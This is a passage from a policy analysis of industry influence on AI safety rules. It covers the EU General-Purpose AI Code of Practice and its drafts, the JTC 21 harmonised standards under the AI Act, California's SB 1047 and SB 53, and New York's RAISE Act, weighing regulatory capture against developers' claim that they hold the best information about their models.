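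Technical argument, industry pressure and the statute all contributed. The shortage of evaluators was a real technical problem, and the exemption for a failed search addressed it directly. The fear of official approval had a basis in the statute. An approval system might well have made the public safer, but the Act doesn't create one, and 13 outside experts couldn't properly have added it to a voluntary code. The companies' complaint about the burden is the least persuasive of the three, because it would apply to almost any useful test.

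The final code kept external evaluation as the general rule. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, and one for a company that has searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. Developers had argued for less external testing and got some of what they wanted, but not a purely voluntary commitment.

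The fear of an approval system also affected when the AI Office would learn about a model. The first draft required companies to send their safety reports before making the decisions they covered, especially before putting a new model on the market. The second draft let companies wait until the day of release, though it encouraged them to send the report two weeks earlier. If a company sent its report and published the model's weights on the same day, the AI Office would discover even a serious mistake in the report too late for a recall.

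Another deletion is relevant to the problem the FAA had with Boeing. The first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same report it used internally to decide whether to release a model. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and might lead legal departments to insist on approving research into a model's risks before it began, and the chairs removed the requirement. The objection is serious, since a rule that discourages people from looking for problems can leave everyone knowing less. But the requirement would have made it harder for a company to show officials a more reassuring account than the one its managers had read. The second draft still called for the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, which is useful only if the company reports it honestly.

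Not every change helped developers. For testing after release, the second draft added a "safe harbour", which protects outside researchers from legal action if they follow agreed rules. Its provisional performance indicators included giving researchers access within 30 days of a formal request and letting them publish after a 60-day notice period. Few respondents had objected to the original provision. The chairs also expanded the section on whistleblower protection because various participants asked for more detail.

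The third draft removed performance indicators and gave companies more choice about how to meet the code's aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). Removing the indicators mattered more for some provisions than others. With a 30-day limit, a researcher can tell when a company is in breach, but if the duty is only to provide sufficient access, the two can disagree about what is sufficient. Other indicators, such as those for risk thresholds, had required little to begin with.

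### Who sets the risk thresholds

The first draft of the code had each company set its own threshold, the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Each company would sort its model's dangers into tiers of severity, including one tier that was intolerable without safeguards. The second draft kept this arrangement but required companies to justify their tiers and, where possible, define them on a scale that allowed comparison between companies. Under the final code, each signatory still defines its own criteria for acceptable risk.

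Suppose two signatories give their models the same 50 hacking exercises. One decides that completing five is unacceptable without further safeguards, while the other sets the threshold at 25. If both models complete ten, only the first company has to add safeguards. One indicator in the second draft was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, and both companies would have met its target of 100%.

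Companies set the thresholds from the start, so lobbying between drafts doesn't explain this arrangement. The chairs asked in the first draft whether a standard or consensus on tiers was forming, and testing methods were too immature for an easy answer. Paskov and colleagues describe studies in which merely rephrasing a benchmark's questions produced substantially different results. A single threshold for every company would have been hard to defend when results depended so much on how a test was run.

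Industry practice had also given the chairs a model to copy. In spring 2024, before the drafting began, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and several leading developers already had safety frameworks that set such thresholds. The chairs named industry best practice as one of their sources. Comparing drafts misses this kind of agenda-setting. The industry's approach may still have been the best available, since the developers had thought about the problem longer than almost anyone else.

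In terms of the economic model of delegation, the code lets developers choose the rule and sets no firm cap on how lax it can be. Under the second draft, companies were to follow any AI Office guidance on thresholds, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. A minimum standard in that guidance would have worked as a cap, and the AI Office could have tightened it as tests improved. Without a cap, the limit on a company's choice is the AI Office's willingness to challenge the company's justification.

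### Who signed and why it mattered

The Commission announced 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that other parts of the Act and the code were profoundly detrimental to innovation. Google signed but warned about the Act's possible effects. Meta refused to sign, having earlier described the second draft as "regulatory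 overreach" in a confidential paper. Chinese developers have not signed either.

Because signing is voluntary, the chairs had to write a code that companies would accept. For example, if following the code cost a developer €10 million a year, and proving compliance independently cost €12 million, including the risk of investigations and fines, the chairs could add up to €2 million of testing a year before refusing to sign became cheaper. If stronger enforcement raised the cost of proving compliance independently to €20 million, they could add up to €10 million.

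During the drafting, the Commission was still more than a year from being able to fine companies, and the American government was pressing it to relax its rules. A threat not to sign therefore gave a developer leverage. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had expressed doubts. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so officials would want to concede just enough to get them.

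On publication day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, invited developers to sign a code "aligned with their needs", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Her remark was promotional and shouldn't be given too much weight. But this pressure to compromise would have existed even if every chair had been entirely independent and every participant had received the same access.

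The code gives less reason to fear that large developers use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. The chairs committed to simpler compliance for small companies, and the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs also let companies meet part of the commitment to outside research by releasing a model under an open-source licence. The industry's known requests were mostly for looser duties, which would usually help small developers too.

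The code is also stricter than the Act in some places. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. They also warn that the discretion left to providers could weaken the constraints on agents.

### Enforcement and revision

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to companies that refused to sign the code as well as to signatories.

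The Commission's powers could make up for some of the chairs' concessions. For example, it could request the internal safety analysis that companies no longer have to submit automatically, or run its own hacking exercises on a model whose developer had chosen a generous threshold. Both would require officials who could recognise a doubtful result. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments currently struggle to provide the expertise and money for such oversight.

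The Commission had less control over the text. The AI Act requires providers to keep information about the energy used to develop their models, but the code appears to excuse them sometimes. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to correct this. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate.

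If the Commission is right about its role, it could reject the code but not amend it. Rejecting the whole code over one clause, just before the duties took effect, would have left companies without an agreed way to comply. A drafter can therefore include quite a few clauses that the approving body dislikes. The chairs had no commercial reason to exploit this, but an industry body with the same power over a text might.

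Signatories also have a continuing role through a taskforce they established, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Its discussions could matter a lot because the practical meaning of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" becomes clear only when someone applies them to a particular model. If the taskforce agreed that a two-week external test was sufficient, companies might treat two weeks as the rule even though no public draft had mentioned it. Publishing such interpretations would let outsiders object to them, as they could with the drafts.

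The chairs' drafts made the AI Office responsible for reviewing the code regularly and let it encourage updates as the technology changed. They also described the code as a possible bridge to formal European standards. Those standards would give companies the presumption of conformity that the code lacks, so developers will have even more reason to influence what the standards require.

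## European technical standards under the AI Act

Unlike the chairs of the code of practice, the people who write the AI Act's technical standards often have a financial interest in the contents, because companies can send employees to the drafting committee. These standards cover what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or help run a power network. The Act allows for similar standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the European Commission had not asked anyone to write them.

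### How a private standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to private standards bodies. The Commission asks one of these bodies for a standard and assesses the result. If the standard satisfies the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity that the code of practice lacks. Companies may ignore the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance some other way.

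The Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. For a program that ranks job applicants, a standard might require the provider to compare how often the program shortlists men and women, and to correct any gap above five percentage points. A provider that did this could sell the program with little fear of a legal challenge, even if many people thought a five-point gap was too large. For most high-risk systems, the provider also assesses compliance itself, so a company could check its product against a standard that its own staff had helped to write.

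Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with physical safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, reports that some commentators see a dilemma. The bodies can either decide for themselves how much discrimination is acceptable, which they arguably have no legitimate authority to do, or look for a consensus, which may not exist, among people with conflicting interests.

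Drafters can reach agreement by standardising a procedure without specifying the result. The standard for the hiring program could require the provider to measure the gap, discuss it and record a decision, without mentioning five points. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the drafting committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

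### How the committee works

In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out a third body, ETSI, reportedly because the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

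A company usually reaches JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. It pays a membership fee, joins the national committee on AI and can then ask to join the national delegation. Experts from the delegations draft the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. The delegations vote on the drafts, and each must follow the position its national committee has agreed. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry before the final vote.

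A small German company can join DIN, Germany's national standards body, but a multinational can join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants can make this harder to notice because they don't have to say publicly who is paying them.

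Experts or their employers normally cover the cost of taking part, including travel. One interviewee in Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* said the widest gap was between people paid by large technology companies to spend 80 hours a week on standards and civil society experts who struggled to find five hours. Another thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. The paper's 50 interviews mostly concerned international bodies, but Corporate Europe Observatory heard similar complaints about JTC 21, including from a non-profit expert who had waited nine months for access to documents.

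The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and cover standards on every subject, not just AI. None of the four has a vote, but Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects.

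Few people write the standards. An officer of one national AI committee said that about 20 of its members kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. A company that can pay two people to write full-time may therefore have more influence than one with ten members who only attend meetings.

### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people whom they themselves or others described as members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The 143 included four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, although more than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies.

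The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and it couldn't confirm every claim. The Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, companies and consultancies could have supplied from 39% to 68% of the total, depending on who the other 57 were. Consultants may also be easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants, because they have more reason to advertise their work.

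In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry supplied most of the participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire from JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

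Both counts could be right. Without the consultancies, companies made up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list, so the counts depend heavily on whether a self-employed consultant with corporate clients is considered independent. Outsiders can't easily check this because the questionnaire's results are on a members-only platform. The Commission can't easily check it either, because the platform's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

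The Commission's main defence is that the work requires people who know how AI products are built, and that companies employ many of them. Companies are also the main users of the finished standards. This repeats the information argument, which justifies including companies in the drafting. It is a weaker reason for letting one company speak through several delegations, since additional employees from the same company are unlikely to add much knowledge.

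A second defence is that national bodies vote, not companies. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, but the standards bodies' rules barred them from departing from the national position. However, companies help decide that position. Industry supplied more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

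### The dispute over an international standard

The best evidence of what companies wanted from JTC 21 concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committees said that large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the AI Act's standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee edited both the international text and JTC 21's work on the same subject.

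Other experts objected that the international standard 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. The standard also uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring program wrongly rejected disabled applicants, a company using the standard's definition could weigh that harm against its own profits.

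The Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and keep only what fitted the Act, so the companies failed to get the standard adopted whole. They still had an advantage, because much of JTC 21's other work also began with international texts. More than a third of its standards in development closely resembled international ones, and six of the seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI by June 2025, most of them adopted from the international bodies.

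Borrowing from international standards saves time and lets a company that sells in many countries follow one set of rules. European experts also helped write some of those standards. But organisations that could barely afford to attend JTC 21 were even less likely to have been present when the international committee wrote the first draft.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards, then extended it to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

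The committee tried to speed up its work by adopting a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Time limits stop a few people from holding up a standard indefinitely, but they are easier to meet for someone who works on standards full-time than for someone with five hours a week.

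As the companies' legal duties approached, the Commission proposed to postpone them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said this was "not about backing down from the rules", only about having standards and guidance ready first (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The EU's governments and Parliament agreed to a delay in 2026. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts moved back 12 months to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

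### Why the standards were late

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately delayed JTC 21 because they preferred the international committees. The companies benefited from the postponement, and the press reported that they had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require showing that the companies deliberately slowed the drafting, and none of this evidence does.

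The dispute over 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, but it counts against the theory that companies delayed the standards deliberately. The companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt 42001, which already existed and would have been the quickest option, and the delay came from resistance to that proposal. If JTC 21 had met its deadline by adopting 42001 unchanged, that would have been better evidence of capture than the delay was.

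Delaying the standards was also risky for companies. If the duties had begun in August 2026 without standards, providers would have had to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity. A large company with many lawyers could have coped with this better than a small one, so some large companies may not have minded the risk. Companies have a stronger incentive to delay the standards if they expect legislators to postpone the law whenever the standards are late. The amended Act sets fixed dates, but legislators have already moved them once.

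A shortage of experts probably explains more. Few people understand AI, European law and the procedures of standards bodies, and fewer still have time to write standards. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. Researchers had not agreed on good methods for handling bias, so extra staff would still have had no established method to put in a standard.

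The consensus rules made this worse. Roberts and Ziosi report that international standards normally take 18 to 36 months, and that attempts to include more people can slow the work further because newcomers reopen questions that were almost settled. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act in July 2024. JTC 21 then had only nine months to finish them based on the final text. The first standard appeared 41 months after the request but 27 months after the final text, which is within the normal range.

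The deadline therefore looks unrealistic for a committee that works by consensus, even one with no companies on it. This will be a weaker excuse for the delay if the standards take much longer. Capture could still affect what the standards require, but the time they took to write is very little evidence either way.

### What the Commission and the courts can do

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't vote or write the text. When a standard is finished, the Commission's own staff check whether it satisfies the Act. Using a checklist, they assess, among other things, whether the standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess standards for earlier laws, but ruled this out for AI after Corporate Europe Observatory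 asked about conflicts of interest.

After the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard doesn't meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, so an objector has to persuade the institution that approved the standard.

As with the code of practice, the Commission can refuse to approve a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions. If it refused a standard and there was nothing to replace it, legislators would also come under pressure to postpone the duties again.

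The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself as a fallback. This power could matter even if the Commission never used it. Companies on JTC 21 would have more reason to accept a demanding standard if they expected the Commission to replace a weak one with a stricter text of its own. In February 2026, however, the Commission said that it had no plans to write common specifications and would reconsider only if a finished standard proved inadequate. It preferred to issue guidance to cover the delay.

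In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to these standards, which standards bodies have traditionally sold. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling applies to a standard only once the Commission has published a reference to it, and does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants.

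The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. According to her *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Court had not decided whether the public may see documents from the drafting process. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness, as the title of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

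Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI companies and the expertise they bring. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but it hardly applies to naming their employers. A rule could let a Microsoft engineer draft a clause as long as this was made public. Without that information, outsiders can't compare a company's requests to JTC 21 with the changes that followed, as they could partly do for the code.

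### Should standards bodies write rules for the frontier?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards are a better way to govern AI than traditional regulation. They think standards bodies draw on more expertise, adapt faster and work more easily across borders. They accept that industry can capture these bodies, but think careful design and government support can keep capture under control. They also argue that critics should compare private standards with real governments, which have their own faults, rather than with an ideal regulator that is expert, fast and democratic.

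JTC 21 is an awkward example for the claim about speed. Mueller and Yoo could reply that they favour competing voluntary standards, whereas JTC 21 writes a single set with legal force, which gives people more reason to fight over every clause. But companies may ignore voluntary standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few companies had adopted the international AI standards.

Mueller and Yoo also rely on the success of standards for the internet and mobile networks. Roberts and Ziosi explain why AI safety may be different. A phone company that ignores a network standard makes phones that don't connect, so it has its own reasons to follow a good one. A company whose AI system harms other people doesn't necessarily lose anything, so it may prefer a weak standard, or none, unless a government or its customers insist on a stronger one.

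Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should stick to "trailing-edge" issues, on which experts already largely agree, and leave "leading-edge" issues to faster institutions, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. For example, a standards body might require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities and keep records, while a safety institute specified the tests and updated them every few months. They based their conclusion on a case study of bias in large language models, which they don't claim represents every problem in AI. Dangerous capabilities may suit slow committees even less than bias does, because the tests go out of date so quickly.

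This division of labour would solve the problem of speed but move the problem of capture to the faster institution, which would set the number of attempts in the cyberattack test instead of the standards body. Roberts and Ziosi note that such institutions work more closely with advanced AI companies than standards bodies do. An industry consortium would know enough to choose the number well, but would have a reason to allow only one attempt. A government institute would have less reason to do so, but would need to find staff with the knowledge to choose well.

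Frontier developers have mostly not taken part in the traditional standards bodies. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent because it had no history of standards work and little incentive to learn the procedures. That could change if the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models.

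## State laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks

California requires each of the largest frontier AI developers to write its own safety framework, so these developers can write safety standards without joining a committee. The law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, but the developer decides how dangerous a model may be and which safeguards the model needs.

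### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have to publish a framework. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company only has to describe its approach to each topic, so it could probably cover another of the ten, the use of outside assessors, by explaining that it seldom uses any.

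When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

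A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The developer may change its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but neither needs approval.

### SB 1047 and the veto

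Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first tried to pass a stricter bill, SB 1047. An early version would have created a state Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Developers would also have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. Its case was a nearly pure form of the information argument. It said AI safety was too young a field for the state to enforce particular practices. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that the division the bill would create would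 know even less, because its staff would have no first-hand experience of building frontier models.

Anthropic proposed that companies publish safety plans whose content the state would neither prescribe nor enforce. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

In August, legislators removed the division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* suggests that this last change resulted partly from opponents' false claim that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. The bill had stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The opponents included researchers at Caltech, so companies were not the only source of pressure.

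According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. His statement is better evidence of a company's influence than anything in the drafts of the EU code, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic had captured the bill or made a good case. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) still opposed the bill that month, arguing that it would hinder innovation and investment.

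Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

His first objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main difference between the two bills is how much they require of the companies they cover.

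### The expert report and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to study how to regulate frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the report at length. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It accepted the main premise of the information argument, that developers have the fullest information about their models, but concluded that they should have to share it with policymakers and outside experts. Accepting that premise therefore doesn't require wanting developers to write the rules.

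Wiener designed SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by adding annual independent audits, according to its analysis that month. Starting in 2030, auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own frameworks. The delay was meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

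By September the audits had gone. The committee's analysis of the new text lists this among many cuts, and gives the purpose as "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors, who may include outside testers and auditors, from the whistleblower protections;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer with annual advice to the Legislature from the Department of Technology;
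- made assessments of the risks from internal use confidential.

Some of the most important changes were in the definitions. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The final law requires a report only if the access results in death, injury or harm that counts as catastrophic. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under this clause to tell the state until such harm occurred, when it might be too late to do much about it.

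The July text also treated the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The final law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A framework could therefore comply with SB 53 without any test of whether a model would help a human hacker.

Not every change favoured developers. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. After the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless it was changed further. They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, but legislators didn't add this.

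The cuts partly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The committee's analysis connects them to the bill's opponents, and the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation provides an account of the public interest that the audits would have served. But the analysis doesn't identify who asked for each cut. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had already vetoed a stronger bill, and elected legislators made the changes in public. Ordinary political compromise explains the cuts about as well as capture does.

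There is much less evidence that SB 53 protects large developers from competition. The trade associations wanted the law to depend on the danger of a model rather than the size of its developer. They cited the expert group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size and mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. There is a good safety argument for covering such companies, but covering them would also have raised costs for small rivals. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

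### Who decides whether safeguards are good enough

Both bills let developers write the first version of their safety plans. They differ in what happens if the plan is inadequate.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety plan | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | The developer's own | The state should not prescribe or enforce the content |
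| Ban on release | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | State action before harm only over missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe |
| Public body | A nine-member board to approve guidance and audit rules | No new regulator | No Frontier Model Division |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | No request |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 15 days |
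| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle serious risks | Direct employees only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | Shared liability after a catastrophe if a poor plan contributed |

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued in court that a developer's plan fell short of reasonable care, even if the developer had followed it. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can act if a developer breaks its plan but not because the plan is weak. In terms of the economic model of delegation, both bills let developers choose their safeguards, but only SB 1047 would have limited how lax those safeguards could be, although nobody knew exactly where a court would set the limit.

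SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal in many respects, including a requirement that developers keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. But it leaves out the liability rule, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". In its August letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices, with only public disapproval to deter them. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability, private regulators or insurance.

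Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Ordinary negligence law still applies in California, and a court might consider a company's published framework after a disaster, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Developers therefore received most of the freedom Anthropic had asked for without the liability that was supposed to make them use it well.

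### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required a safety framework, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident and protected contractors as well as employees. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

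Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended version drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

New York kept the 72-hour deadline, though. Anthropic had told California that this deadline would be more likely to distract people dealing with an incident than to help them. New York also made an office in its Department of Financial Services responsible for overseeing developers. The office can't make up for the missing ban, but over time its staff might learn enough to tell legislators which frameworks are too weak.

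### The case for letting developers write frameworks

The best argument for these laws is that nobody yet knows how to write a good detailed standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It finds that the international standards are often abstract and were not designed for frontier AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, and several generations of models may be released and replaced in that time.

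The companies' frameworks contained useful ideas that the general standards lacked. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, first run a quick check for signs of a dangerous capability and test more thoroughly if they find any. Some frameworks also provide for outside testers. If a legislature had required one method by statute, companies might have had less freedom to find better ones.

Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies' safety practices. If one company tests whether its models can deceive the people monitoring them and another doesn't, a researcher can ask the second company why, and legislators can later require all companies to run such tests. Before SB 53, as Anthropic pointed out in its August letter, nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans or test results. California can now penalise such statements, unless the company made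 them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Competition could also encourage developers to be candid, since customers and employees may prefer a company that explains how it handles danger. Anthropic predicted a "race to the top", but a year later it told the Assembly committee that, without SB 53, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, competition doesn't reliably reward candour, and the law is useful mainly because it stops a company from gaining an advantage by saying nothing.

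### The limits of a company's own promises

Suppose one developer's framework promises to give its model ten attempts at each exercise in a cyberattack test, and another's promises one. If the first developer runs only eight, it has broken its framework and may owe $1 million, while the second can run one and comply fully. A company's lawyers might well advise it to promise less. The law makes companies more honest about what they do, but may also discourage them from committing to do more.

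Vague promises are even safer for developers. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually described their thresholds in words, often as a scenario to avoid, and seldom explained why they had chosen them. Aviation standards, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The companies' frameworks also rarely linked a threshold to the likelihood or severity of harm. They left unclear whether the same tier meant the same level of risk for biological weapons as for cyberattacks, and how a company would convert a test score into an estimate of real danger.

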